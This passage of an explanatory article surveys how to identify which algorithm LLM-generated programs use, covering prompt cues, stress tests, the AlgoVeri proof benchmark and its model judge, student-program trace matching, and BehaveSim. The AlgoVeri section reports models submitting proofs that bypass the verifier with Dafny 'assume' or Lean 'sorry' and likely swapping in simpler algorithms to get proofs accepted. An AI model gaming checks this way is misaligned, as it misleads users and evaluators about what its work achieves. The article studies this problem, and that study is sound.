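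The same Fibonacci task provides the best evidence that irrelevant details matter. With no cue, 35% of programs kept only the last two numbers. With a random identifier in the prompt, such as a meaningless reference code, the share was between 68% and 84%. The no-cue share was 46% in another set of runs, but every identifier raised the share by more than that 11-point difference. Almost any extra text seems to be able to push models towards the conventional solution, at least on this task.

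The wording of a meaningful cue may matter as well. Four ways of telling the models that speed mattered raised the share of programs using matrix exponentiation, a fast method for Fibonacci numbers, from 0% to between 14% and 41%. Narula and colleagues conclude that meaning drives the effect and surface form adds almost nothing. The claim about meaning is convincing, but the 27-point spread between phrasings is too large to dismiss.

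### Cues that also change the pass rate

Matrix exponentiation relies on the equation

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}^{n} = \begin{pmatrix} F_{n+1} & F_n \\ F_n & F_{n-1} \end{pmatrix}$$

where F_n is the nth Fibonacci number. Squaring the matrix ten times gives its 1,024th power, so the program needs far fewer steps than one that computes every Fibonacci number along the way. It also gives the programmer more chances to make a mistake. The table shows how the models' choices and results changed with the role they had to play:

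| Persona | Matrix exponentiation | Last two numbers only | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 43% | 14% | 80% |
| Competitive programmer | 31% | 40% | 86% |
| None | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| Senior engineer | 0% | 91% | 100% |
| Junior developer | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The academic persona lowered the pass rate mainly because GPT-5 failed all five of its runs, which made up five of the seven failures. Claude used matrix exponentiation under the same persona and passed every time. Most of the faulty matrix programs in the study failed at n = 2 or below, so the errors were usually in the starting cases. When the researchers asked GPT-5 directly for matrix exponentiation, it passed all five runs.

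Some other large shifts also involve programs that fail. The rate-limiting task asks for an exact count of recent requests. Under the space cue, 71% of the classified programs used counters that group requests into blocks of time, up from 5% with no cue. But only 4 of the 35 programs passed, so in this case the tests did detect that something had changed. Grouped counters lose the exact time of each request, which probably explains many of the failures.

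On the expression task, the pass rate was higher when more programs used a risky method. The program must calculate the value of a text such as "2 + 3 * 4". It can parse the text step by step, or hand it to Python's `eval`, which runs any text as code. This is dangerous if a stranger supplies the text, because it could contain a command to delete files. When the prompt described the project as a prototype, 70% of programs used `eval` and 97% passed. When it described a job interview, 6% used `eval` and 63% passed. Narula and colleagues blame `eval` for the task's low pass rate, but these figures are evidence against that.

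### What harder tests can expose

Narula and colleagues also ran two stress tests to find programs that are too slow or that crash on large inputs. One asks for the 36th Fibonacci number within a second, and the other uses a lopsided tree 2,000 levels deep. Of 2,775 plain recursive programs, 735 (26.5%) failed. Nearly all of these failures came from the tree test:

| Stress test | Method | Programs | Failed |
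|---|---|---|---|
| Fibonacci | Plain recursion | 443 | 8.1% |
| Fibonacci | Recursion with stored answers | 265 | 49.8% |
| Fibonacci | Last two numbers only | 3,362 | 4.6% |
| Fibonacci | Matrix exponentiation | 166 | 7.8% |
| Tree | Recursion | 2,332 | 30.0% |
| Tree | Explicit stack | 1,711 | 19.0% |
| Tree | Morris traversal | 70 | 20.0% |

Plain recursion makes about 48 million function calls to reach the 36th Fibonacci number, which would normally take Python more than a second, but 92% of these programs passed. Recursion with stored answers needs only about 70 calls, yet half of those programs failed. Either many programs had the wrong label or something other than the amount of work caused the failures.

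The tree results also depend on more than the method. Python stops a program when its function calls nest too deeply. The default limit is 1,000, but a program can raise it (Martelli, 2003, *Python in a Nutshell*). An ordinary recursive traversal of a tree 2,000 levels deep should crash under the default limit, yet 70% of the recursive programs passed, so something had probably raised it. Of the programs with an explicit stack, 19% failed even though they don't need nested calls. The 11-point difference in failure rates is a better guide to how much recursion increased failures in this experiment than the 26.5%.

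A stress test needs the right input as well as a strict limit. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two Fibonacci programs, one using recursion and the other a loop. They take almost the same time at n = 3, but the difference is about a millionfold at n = 40. How hard an input is depends on more than its size, though. Some versions of quicksort are much slower on a list in reverse order than on a shuffled list of the same length.

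Yang and colleagues designed a system to find such inputs. It compares a fast and a slow run of a program on similar inputs, and a language model suggests conditions that might explain the difference, such as a list being in reverse order. The system adds checks for these conditions to the program, and a fuzzer then searches for inputs that meet them. One of their example programs looks for whole numbers x and y, zero or greater, such that ax + by = c, by trying one pair after another. If a = 2, b = 4 and c = 9,999, there is no solution because the left side is always even, so the program searches to the end. With c = 10,000 it can stop almost at once, although the input is slightly larger.

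Even benchmarks designed to measure speed often lack suitable inputs. In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined four such benchmarks, with 1,538 tasks in total. Each task comes with a standard solution and a supposedly faster one. The researchers ran both solutions 30 times on the benchmark's own tests and found a statistically significant improvement in speed in only 6.11% of tasks.

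Le and colleagues inspected 308 of the tasks without a significant difference. In 15 of them the two solutions were identical, but in 209 the second solution used an algorithm or data structure that should have been faster. One task is to check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard solution tries every group of three, so its work grows with the cube of the list's length. The other stores the numbers it would need to complete a group and looks them up, so its work grows with the square. The longest list in the tests had six numbers, which is probably too short for this difference to show.

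Le and colleagues then had language models write tests to make slow programs run longer. The tests exposed a significant difference in 45% or 49% of the 209 tasks, depending on which model wrote them. Better inputs might expose some of the remaining differences, but others may be too small to matter in practice.

A time limit may not distinguish recursive traversal from traversal with an explicit stack, just as it may not distinguish mergesort from heapsort. Both traversals visit every node once, and both need more memory as the tree gets deeper. If the recursion limit is high enough, a deeper tree may not distinguish them either. Measuring memory use on a very deep tree could distinguish Morris traversal from both. To detect `eval`, a tester could supply a harmless command in place of arithmetic and see whether the program runs it. But that input is outside the task, and the test would miss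 a program that checks its input and rejects the command before calling `eval`.

A stress test also doesn't identify which method a failing program uses. A sorting program that takes too long might use insertion sort, bubble sort or a badly written mergesort, and somebody has to read the code to find out which.

### Naming the algorithm

Narula and colleagues found that naming the algorithm in the prompt was the most reliable way to control which one the model used. They tried this in 120 runs across three tasks and three models, and every program passed its tests. The classifier's label matched the requested name exactly in only 73 runs, but in 118 when they accepted different names for the same method, such as "bottom-up tabulation" for "dynamic programming". In the other two runs, GPT-5 used an explicit stack when the prompt asked for Morris traversal.

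*The Invisible Lottery* says in its plain-language summary that naming the algorithm "eliminates the lottery". This overstates the result of a small experiment that used well-known algorithms and had two exceptions. Users also have to know which algorithm they want before they can name it. For those who don't, the paper recommends keeping the surrounding context the same from run to run and checking which algorithm the model chose.

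Users who do name an algorithm also need to check that the program uses it. Both of GPT-5's stack programs passed all their tests, so a user who relied on the tests would have believed the programs used Morris traversal.

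## Programs proved correct that use a different algorithm from the one requested

A proof that a program's output is right for every input covers the cases that testing misses, but it doesn't show which algorithm the program uses. In *AlgoVeri*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write 77 textbook algorithms and prove them correct. Some of the proved programs used a simpler algorithm than the one requested.

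### What a proof covers

A *specification* states precisely what a program must do. It has a precondition, which the inputs must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the outputs must satisfy. For the sum from 1 to n, the precondition is that n is a whole number, zero or greater. The postcondition is that the result equals S(n), where S(0) = 0 and S(n) = S(n − 1) + n for n > 0.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, write the claim to be proved as

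$$\forall x,\; P(x) \rightarrow Q(x, C(x))$$

This means that for every input x that satisfies the precondition P, the output C(x) of program C satisfies the postcondition Q.

Proofs about loops usually rely on a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before every pass. For the summation loop, the invariant is that `total` equals S(i − 1) before the program adds i. It is true before the first pass, because `total` is 0 and i is 1. If it is true before one pass, then adding i makes `total` equal to S(i − 1) + i, which is S(i), so it is also true before the next. After the program adds n, `total` equals S(n). This argument covers infinitely many inputs. The table of stored answers cannot be proved correct in this way, because it gives a wrong answer at n = 6.

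A *machine-checked proof* is written in a formal language so that software can check every step. AlgoVeri uses three systems. In Dafny and Verus (which checks Rust programs), the author supplies invariants and other hints, and an automated solver fills in the reasoning between them. In Lean, the author gives commands that build the whole proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it. This is consistent with Rice's theorem because the author has to find the proof and the software only checks it. A correct program still fails if its author cannot supply a proof that the system accepts.

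The program C appears in the formula above only through its output C(x), so if two programs return the same output for every allowed input, either both satisfy the specification or neither does. For example, a sorting specification requires the output to be in order and to contain each number as many times as the input does. As Zhao and colleagues point out, bubble sort and merge sort both satisfy it.

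One of AlgoVeri's tasks is to use linear search, which checks a list from the start, to find the position of the first value in a sorted list that is at least some target. The postcondition is that every value before that position is below the target and every value from there on is not. Binary search, which halves the part of the list left to search at each step, returns the same position. Although it is the wrong method for this task, it would be faster, needing about 20 comparisons on a list of a million numbers, while linear search may need a million.

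Another task asks for the Edmonds–Karp algorithm, which finds the most that can flow through a network whose links have limited capacity. The algorithm repeatedly picks a shortest route with spare capacity and sends as much as possible along it. The specification requires the returned value to be the largest of any valid flow, so any correct method satisfies it. The Dafny file mentions Edmonds–Karp only in a comment, which the verifier ignores.

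### Adding a judge

Zhao and colleagues therefore added a second check. Each model received a description of the task and its specification, wrote a program and a proof, and had 15 rounds to repair them using the verifier's error messages. If the verifier accepted the result, a language model, the *model judge*, read the description and the code, wrote an analysis, and answered yes or no to whether the program used the requested algorithm. Its instructions include the example of a student who proves bubble sort correct when the task was to implement quicksort.

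In Dafny, the verifier accepted Gemini-3 Flash's work on 55.84% of the tasks, but only 40.26% also passed the judge. The table gives some of the results as numbers of tasks out of 77, before and after the judge's decision:

| Model | Attempts per task | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Flash | 1 | 43 → 31 | 20 → 19 | 7 → 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 34 → 22 | 10 → 8 | 20 → 11 |
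| Devstral-2-123B | 10 | 26 → 14 | 11 → 10 | 5 → 5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 25 → 23 | 10 → 10 | 5 → 5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 10 | 27 → 26 | 9 → 8 | 4 → 4 |

The drop varies widely between models. Devstral-2 and Qwen3-Next had proofs accepted for almost the same number of Dafny tasks, but the judge's check removed 12 of Devstral-2's and only one of Qwen3-Next's.

### Union-Find without path compression

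Zhao and colleagues give Union-Find without path compression as their example of a simplified algorithm. Union-Find tracks which items belong to the same group. Each item stores a link to a parent, and the item at the top of each group, called the root, is its own parent. The program finds an item's group by following the links up to the root, and merges two groups by linking one root to the other.

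*Path compression* adds a second step to each search. Once the program has found the root, it goes back over the items it passed and links each of them directly to the root:

```
def find(parent, x):
    root = x
    while parent[root] != root:
        root = parent[root]
    while parent[x] != root:      # path compression
        next_item = parent[x]
        parent[x] = root
        x = next_item
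    return root
```

The function returns the same root without the second loop, because that loop changes only the number of links between an item and its root. If the rule for choosing which root goes on top does not depend on path length, later merges link the same roots with or without the loop, and later searches return the same answers.

The running time can be very different. Suppose that a series of merges has produced a chain of five items, in which 1 links to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 to 5. The program then looks up the root of each item in turn:

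| Search for the root of | Links followed without compression | Links followed with compression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 7 |

For a chain of n items, the totals are n(n − 1)/2 and 2n − 3. With a million items, that is about 500 billion links without compression and about 2 million with it. (Relinking the items adds roughly another million steps.)

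Leaving out path compression slows the program much less if it always links the smaller group's root to the larger one's. An item then moves one link further from its root only when its group at least doubles in size, which can happen at most 19 times with a million items. A search therefore follows at most 19 links, compared with a nearly constant average when the program also uses path compression.

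Path compression also makes the proof harder, because it changes the stored links during a search and the author has to prove that no item's root changes. A model that keeps revising until the verifier accepts its work is therefore probably more likely to leave out path compression. Ordinary tests don't have this effect, because path compression adds only a few lines of code.

### What the drop measures

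Wrong algorithms may not account for all of Gemini-3 Flash's fall from 43 to 31, because Zhao and colleagues describe two kinds of failure in the models' outputs, simplified algorithms and proofs that bypass the verifier. In Dafny, for instance, `assume P` makes the verifier take the statement P as given. If P is a contradiction, anything follows from it, including the claim that the program is correct. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof.

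Under its instructions, the judge must also reject a program that calls a ready-made function, even if that function implements the requested algorithm, because the benchmark tests whether models can do the work themselves.

The paper does not report how many programs failed for each reason. It also does not name the model used as the judge or give any measure of its accuracy, such as a comparison with human reviewers. If the judge made no mistakes, the share of Gemini-3 Flash's verified Dafny programs with a changed algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 28%. Mistakes by the judge would widen that range. For example, a judge that wrongly rejected one faithful program in ten would account for about three of the 12 rejections.

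Some Lean results suggest that bypassed proofs played a part. With one attempt per task, GPT-OSS-120B had 12.6% of its Lean programs verified, more than Gemini-3 Flash's 9.1%, although it did far worse in Dafny. After the judge's check, its score was 7.0% and Gemini's was 7.8%. However, a tendency to choose easier algorithms would also explain these results.

A mechanical check could separate the two causes. *Eureka* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a proving service that runs such a check on every submission. The checker confirms that the theorem statement is unchanged, rejects `sorry` and any axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, then has the kernel check the proof again. If a judge saw only the programs that passed, its decisions would depend mainly on the algorithm.

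Eureka wrote and proved programs for all 77 AlgoVeri tasks in Lean, while Gemini-3 Flash had done so for only seven. EasyProver, introduced a month earlier in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026), also resolved all 77 using the same checker. But the checker does not examine which algorithm a program uses, and the Eureka paper reports no other check of this. Eureka's 100% is therefore comparable with the figures from before the judge's decision, and we cannot tell from it how many of the 77 programs use the requested algorithm.

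### Specifications that require too little

If the specification is weak, a proof can also fail to determine a program's outputs. One task in VeriCoding, an earlier benchmark, is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list. For the list 3, 1, 2, 5, the answer is 3, the length of 1, 2, 5. Zhao and colleagues point out that VeriCoding's Dafny specification requires only a result between zero and the length of the list, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies it. AlgoVeri's version requires that some increasing subsequence has the returned length and that none is longer.

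Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured a similar problem in an existing method that has a language model write programs in Dafny and then translates them into Python. On HumanEval, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition at all, so it had checked, for example, that they would stop, but not that their results were right. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the specification. Vempaty and colleagues caution that this figure is not a count of meaningful proofs, since a useful postcondition may refer to no such definition and a trivial one may refer to several. They also note that the method's example prompt contained no postcondition, an omission the model probably imitated.

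These programs may return wrong outputs, and a stronger postcondition could exclude the ones that do. But a postcondition about outputs alone could not exclude Union-Find without path compression, because it returns the same outputs as the version with path compression.

### Adding the method to the specification

A specification can cover more than outputs, for example by limiting the number of steps a program takes. *Time credits* are a way to prove such limits. Each step uses up one credit, so a program that can finish with k credits takes at most k steps. Researchers have used this technique to prove the running time of algorithms including Union-Find, according to *Formalization of security* (2026).

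A strict enough step limit would exclude Union-Find without path compression, but not *path halving*, a variant that links every other item on the path to its grandparent, because it is about as fast as full compression. Like a time limit, a step limit only separates slow methods from fast ones. It also cannot enforce a request for the slower method, since merge sort easily meets any reasonable limit for bubble sort on long lists.

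Proved step counts are not running times either. *CrossCheck I* (2026), which presents machine-checked limits on the cost of programs, assumes that each unit of cost takes one unit of time on the target machine.

The specification could instead describe the stored data. For Union-Find, it could require that after each search, every item on the path links directly to the root. This excludes path halving as well as the version without compression. But a program could also meet the requirement by relinking every item in the collection, which would take at least a million steps per search for a million items. A step limit would exclude that program too. The remaining programs would differ mostly in details, such as whether they relink the items in a loop or by recursion, and few people would call those different algorithms.

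A specification can therefore nearly determine which method a program uses, but someone has to work out the right conditions for each algorithm. The conditions can also be too strict, like the narrow tests in SWE-bench. For example, a user who only wants a fast Union-Find would have no reason to use conditions that reject path halving.

A sorting algorithm is harder to specify because the finished list doesn't show how the program produced it, so the specification would have to cover the intermediate lists. It could require the k largest numbers to be at the end, in order, after k passes. Bubble sort meets this condition, but so does a selection sort that finds the largest remaining number and swaps it into place. Starting from 4, 3, 2, 1, the first pass of bubble sort gives 3, 2, 1, 4 and that of selection sort gives 1, 3, 2, 4. Allowing swaps only between neighbouring numbers would rule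 out the selection sort. The record of intermediate lists must also come from the program's actual steps, since a merge sort program could otherwise sort the list first and then generate a record that meets the conditions.

A verification process can also enforce the choice of algorithm outside the specification. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) have a language model turn a published algorithm into pseudocode and write a specification for it. After a person reviews and approves both, software generates the Dafny program from the pseudocode. The model may then add only *ghost code*, which helps the proof but has no effect when the program runs, and automatic checks reject any other change. The researchers applied this process to 37 algorithms, including the Hopcroft–Tarjan test for whether a network stays connected after the removal of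 any two points.

Under these rules, a model cannot drop path compression to make the proof easier. If the pseudocode already lacks path compression, the person who approves it has to notice, because the verifier will accept either version. The process leaves the model little choice of algorithm, so it suits someone who wants a proof of a particular method. AlgoVeri tests whether models can write the program themselves, so someone still has to compare the finished code with the request.

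## Matching traces of student programs

Teachers had to compare students' code with an intended method long before language models wrote programs. An online course may collect thousands of correct programs for one exercise, and the most useful advice for each student depends on how their program works. Gulwani, Radiček and Zuleger (2014), in *Feedback Generation for Performance Problems in Introductory Programming Assignments*, studied 24 exercises on Pex4Fun, a website that shows students an input on which their program fails. Students wrote 3,048 correct programs, and on average about 60% of them had performance problems.

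Measuring running time would not have been enough, because two equally slow programs may need different advice. One exercise asks whether two texts are anagrams, meaning that they contain the same letters in a different order. The slow programs used three strategies:

- Counting: for each letter of one text, count how often it occurs in both.
- Sorting: sort the letters of both texts and compare the results.
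- Removing: for each letter of one text, delete one copy of it from the other.

A student who used counting should count all the letters once, before the main loop, but that advice would make little sense to a student who used removing.

### Marking the key values

Here are Python versions of two of the strategies. In the second, the call to `replace` deletes the first copy of the letter.

```
def counting(s, t):
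    if len(s) != len(t):
        return False
    for ch in s:
        in_s = s.count(ch)
        in_t = t.count(ch)
        if in_s != in_t:
            return False
    return True

def removing(s, t):
    if len(s) != len(t):
        return False
    for ch in s:
        if ch not in t:
            return False
        t = t.replace(ch, "", 1)
    return True
```

Both return `True` for "aba" and "baa", but they compute different values along the way:

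| Letter | Counting: `in_s` | Counting: `in_t` | Removing: what is left of `t` |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 | "ba" |
| b | 1 | 1 | "a" |
| a | 2 | 2 | "" |

In the 2014 method, the teacher writes a sample program for each strategy and marks its *key values* with an `observe` statement. The marked program is the strategy's specification. For counting, the teacher could mark `in_s` and `in_t`, which gives the key values 2, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2. The removing program doesn't match, because none of its lines produces the values 2, 1, 2.

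Suppose a student counts with a loop instead of calling `count`, adding 1 to `in_s` each time the letter appears in `s`, and then does the same for `in_t` and `t`. The line that adds 1 to `in_s` produces 1 and 2 for the first letter, 1 for the second, and 1 and 2 for the third. The key values 2, 1, 2 appear in that order among 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, and the key values for `in_t` also appear in order, so the program matches.

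More precisely, a trace here is a list of pairs, each with a line ℓ and the value v it produced. Let the specification's trace be (ℓ₁, v₁), …, (ℓₙ, vₙ) and the student's be (ℓ′₁, v′₁), …, (ℓ′ₘ, v′ₘ). The student's program matches if there is a function π that assigns a different line of it to each marked line, and there are positions k₁ < k₂ < … < kₙ such that

$$\pi(\ell_i) = \ell'_{k_i} \quad \text{and} \quad v_i = v'_{k_i} \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

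The same π must work for every input the teacher has chosen. Gulwani and colleagues adapted this rule from Milner's idea of one program simulating another, but their check covers only those inputs.

The rule allows the student's program to do extra work. That is fine for a slow strategy, since a program that does the slow steps and something else is still slow. But a program could do all the steps of a fast strategy and then something slow, so the method has a stricter rule for fast strategies. The matched lines may not produce any extra values, and the specification must account for every loop and every call to a library function (a ready-made function that comes with the language).

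Students also vary the details of a strategy. One anagram program splits the text at each copy of a letter and counts the pieces, which always gives one more than the number of copies. Its values are 3, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. The teacher can add a switch to the specification so that it accepts either version. Two other programs overwrite removed letters, one with "#" and the other with a space. For these, the teacher can supply a way to compare only the letters.

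The teacher has to choose inputs that reach the slow code in the students' programs. Two texts of different lengths would be useless, because the counting programs stop at the length check. One or two inputs were enough for each exercise.

Finding π is an NP-complete problem, so no known method is fast in every case. In one exercise, a specification with 13 marked places and a program with 110 recorded ones allowed about 10²⁶ assignments. The software first compares the places pair by pair and rules out pairs whose values cannot match, which left at most 866 assignments to try. Checking a program took less than half a second on average for most exercises.

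### How much work the teacher did

When a program matches no specification, the teacher reads it and either writes a new specification or loosens an existing one. Gulwani and colleagues did this themselves for two sets of exercises:

| | Existing exercises | New exercises for a university course |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises | 3 | 21 |
| Correct programs | 2,316 | 732 |
| Strategies | 16 | 66 |
| Programs read | 66 (3%) | 149 (20%) |
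| Time | 95 minutes | 266 minutes |

The work depends mainly on the number of strategies, so the method saves more effort in a large course than in a small one.

Every program eventually matched the specification for its strategy, so key values can separate the strategies in these exercises. The result doesn't give an error rate for new programs, because the researchers revised the specifications until these same programs matched. They also designed the specification language, so other teachers might need more time to write specifications.

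### Comparing every variable

CLARA, a later system by the same researchers, compares all of a program's variables, so no teacher has to mark any. Gulwani, Radiček and Zuleger (2016), in *Automated Clustering and Program Repair for Introductory Programming Assignments*, built it to repair students' incorrect programs using expressions from correct ones. It first sorts the correct programs into clusters. Two programs belong to the same cluster if they meet two conditions:

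1. Their loops have the same arrangement.
2. Their variables form pairs, with none left over, and the two variables in each pair take the same values in the same order on every test input.

One exercise is to find the derivative of a polynomial from a list of its coefficients. The list [6.3, 7.6, 12.14] stands for 6.3 + 7.6x + 12.14x², and its derivative is [7.6, 24.28]. One student extends a list called `deriv` with `[float(i)*poly[i]]`. Another appends `float(poly[e]*e)` to a list called `result`. Both lists start empty, then become [7.6], then [7.6, 24.28]. The programs' other variables also have matching values, so the programs are in the same cluster. Students in that cluster wrote this list update in 15 different ways.

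CLARA therefore ignores variable names, the way a student writes an expression, and the arrangement of `if` statements that contain no loops. Its matching rule is an equivalence relation for a given set of inputs.

An extra loop, an extra variable or a different order of values puts a program in a different cluster. The summation loop that counts up and the one that counts down would be in separate clusters because their running totals differ. Even a copy of the original loop would be in a different cluster from the original if it stored an intermediate result in an extra variable.

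CLARA's rule can also group programs that use different methods. In Python, `sum(range(n + 1))` adds every integer from 0 to n, while `n * (n + 1) // 2` uses the formula. Neither program contains an explicit loop, and their only variables are the input and the result, so the rule would put them in the same cluster. The 2014 method could separate them because it records calls to library functions.

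CLARA produced a large number of clusters from an online course:

| Exercise | Correct programs | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Find the derivative of a polynomial | 1,472 | 532 |
| Return every other element of a list-like object | 9,001 | 454 |
| Calculate the value of a polynomial | 2,500 | 234 |

The number of clusters would be a poor measure of algorithmic diversity. The polynomial derivative exercise produced 532 clusters, but few people would say that there are that many methods for finding a derivative. In the 2014 study, which used other exercises, no exercise needed more than seven strategies. The extra clusters do little harm when the goal is repair, because they give CLARA more models to choose from. It repaired 97% of 4,293 incorrect programs, and only 35 of the failures occurred because no correct program had the same loops.

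The condition on loops caused more trouble on other data. Chowdhury, Contractor and Rivero (2024), in *Flexible Control Flow Graph Alignment for Delivering Data-Driven Feedback*, tested CLARA on 20 popular problems from the contest site Codeforces, where it repaired only 5% of incorrect programs. They then changed CLARA to line up parts of two programs that contain similar operations, even if the overall structures differ, and to rearrange the incorrect program to fit. The changed version repaired 46%, but the experiment did not test whether the programs it lines up use the same method.

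### Values that every implementation computes

Plagiarism detectors such as JPlag look for copied code, so they can miss a new program that uses a patented algorithm. In *A First Step Towards Algorithm Plagiarism Detection*, Zhang, Jhi and colleagues (2012) tried to detect such programs from *core values*, the values that every implementation of an algorithm has to compute from a given input. Their software records values while the suspect program runs, so it doesn't need the source code.

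They found core values in three ways. An expert can mark the important variables in one implementation. Software can instead mark every statement that depends on the input and affects the output. The last option is to run several independently written implementations on the same input and keep only the values that appear in all of them, in the same order. The resulting list is the algorithm's signature, and the similarity score is the share of it that also appears, in order, in the suspect program's trace:

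$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence}}{\text{length of the signature}}$$

One test used five programs that find the maximum flow through a network. Four used Ford–Fulkerson, the general method that includes Edmonds–Karp, and the fifth used push–relabel. When the signature came from three of the Ford–Fulkerson programs, the fourth scored at least 0.787 and the push–relabel program at most 0.164. The gap is large, but the test covered only these five programs.

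A program that computes many values can match another program's trace by accident. To find the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, Euclid's algorithm computes the remainders 12 and then 6. A brute-force program that tries 18, 17, 16 and so on down to 6 also passes through 12 and then 6. Zhang and colleagues got a high score for two such programs. They removed the false matches by also recording which values a program computes from which others, and comparing chains of dependent values.

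The 2014 rule for slow strategies has the same weakness. If a teacher marked only the nonzero remainders, the brute-force countdown would match for every pair of numbers, so testing more inputs would not help. Marking the final remainder of 0 would fix this, because the countdown stops before it reaches 0.

Core values work poorly for sorting, because sorting mostly compares and moves numbers and computes few new ones. No single threshold score separates programs that share an algorithm from those that don't. In a test on finding the convex hull of a set of points (the outline a rubber band would make around them), a program with the same algorithm scored only about 0.65 because its author had optimised it to do fewer calculations. Zhang and colleagues therefore report a score and let the user decide whether the algorithms match.

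### The cost of choosing the values

Each of these methods requires someone to decide which intermediate values matter. For the anagram exercise, Gulwani and colleagues marked only the sorted text in the sorting strategy, so bubble sort and insertion sort both match. That makes sense when the advice is to avoid sorting altogether. In an exercise on sorting itself, a teacher would probably want to mark the intermediate lists as well. CLARA's designers decided that every variable matters in every exercise, which is why CLARA separates so many similar programs.

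Someone still has to decide which implementations count as "the same algorithm" before finding the core values they share. For 48 and 18, the subtraction version of Euclid's algorithm computes 30, 12, 6 and 6. A signature taken from the division version alone would contain 12, 6 and the final 0. A signature taken from both versions would contain only 12 and 6, so it would no longer distinguish one version from the other.

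Marking values by hand also takes time. In the 2014 study, it took 361 minutes for 24 exercises, or about 15 minutes each. At that rate, marking the 1,840 contest problems in TCGBench would take about 460 hours, and probably more because contest problems are harder. Automatic scoring of partial solutions is attractive partly because it could avoid this work.

On an unfamiliar task, the teacher may not know the strategies beforehand and has to find them by reading programs that match no existing specification. An unmatched program may still use a known strategy. In the 2014 study, the researchers read 215 unmatched programs and found 82 strategies. If each strategy was new only the first time it appeared, the other 133 programs (62%) used a known strategy in a form that the specification had not allowed for. Someone looking for new algorithms in AI-written code would face the same problem,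 since most of the programs flagged as new could be familiar methods.

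## Comparing sequences of partial solutions

A sorting program holds a partly sorted list for most of its run, and a route planner holds a partly built route. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) compares programs by these partial solutions. Its similarity score, BehaveSim, doesn't require anyone to choose key values by hand for each method, but someone still has to decide what counts as a partial solution.

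Zhang and Lu designed BehaveSim for *automated algorithm design*, in which a language model writes thousands of candidate programs for one task and software keeps the best. Nobody writes down the idea behind each candidate, so it is hard to tell a new method from a rewrite of an old one. BehaveSim compares *partial-solution sequences*, the successive intermediate answers that programs build. Zhang and Lu call these sequences problem-solving trajectories.

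They describe this as comparing behaviour, but other researchers use "behaviour" to mean outputs alone. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) defines the distance between two programs' behaviour as the share of inputs on which their outputs differ, so the loop and the formula would have a distance of 0.

### From two runs to a score

Calculating BehaveSim takes four steps:

1. Run both programs on the same problem from the same starting point. Record their sequences X = (x₁, …, x_m) and Y = (y₁, …, y_n), from the starting point to the final answer.
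2. Measure the distance d between each solution in X and each solution in Y. For lists and routes, this is the *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other, divided by the largest possible edit distance for the problem. For numerical solutions, it is the straight-line distance divided by an upper limit.
3. Align the two sequences so that matching solutions are as close as possible, and turn the remaining distance into a similarity.
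4. Repeat for other problems and starting points, and take the average.

The alignment uses *dynamic time warping*, a technique from speech recognition, where two people may say the same word at different speeds. An alignment π is a list of pairs that begins with (x₁, y₁) and ends with (x_m, y_n). Each new pair moves forward one place in X, in Y or in both. A solution can therefore have several partners, but every solution has at least one. The cost of the cheapest alignment is

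$$\mathrm{DTW}(X,Y) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} d(x_i, y_j)$$

The software does not need to try every alignment. It fills in a table in which D(i, j) is the lowest cost of aligning the first i solutions of X with the first j of Y:

$$D(i,j) = d(x_i,y_j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

The table starts with D(1, 1) = d(x₁, y₁), and entries along the edges use only the neighbours that exist. *A Machine-Checked Theory of Dynamic Time Warping in Lean 4* (Maruthachalam, 2026) proves that the last entry, D(m, n), is the lowest possible cost.

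The table has m × n entries, so it becomes too large to manage for very long records. *Scalable Comparison of JavaScript V8 Bytecode Traces* (2019) describes a tool for aligning records of a web browser's internal instructions, built because simple alignment methods did not scale to them. Partial-solution sequences are usually much shorter.

The similarity of two sequences, and then of two programs A and B, is

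$$\mathrm{Sim}(X,Y) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{DTW}(X,Y)}{\min(m,n)}$$

$$\mathrm{BehaveSim}(A,B) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{Sim}(\mathcal{T}(A,I,s),\, \mathcal{T}(B,I,s))\big]\Big]$$

Here 𝒯(A, I, s) is A's sequence on problem I from starting point s, and the two expectations are averages over problems and starting points. If a program makes random choices, one can fix the random numbers, or run it several times and compare the range of solutions at each step.

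### Insertion sort and bubble sort

Insertion sort takes each number in turn and swaps it to the left until it is in place. Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Zhang and Lu give these as an example of different algorithms with identical outputs. Whether their partial solutions differ depends on when one records them. Starting from [3, 2, 1], the sequences are:

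| New entry after each | Insertion sort | Bubble sort |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 321, 231, 123 | 321, 213, 123 |
| Swap | 321, 231, 213, 123 | 321, 231, 213, 123 |

With one entry per pass, only the middle lists differ. Turning 231 into 213 takes two edits, deleting the 3 and inserting it at the end. The table for the alignment, in edits, has insertion sort's lists down the side and bubble sort's along the top:

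| | 321 | 213 | 123 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **321** | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| **231** | 2 | 2 | 4 |
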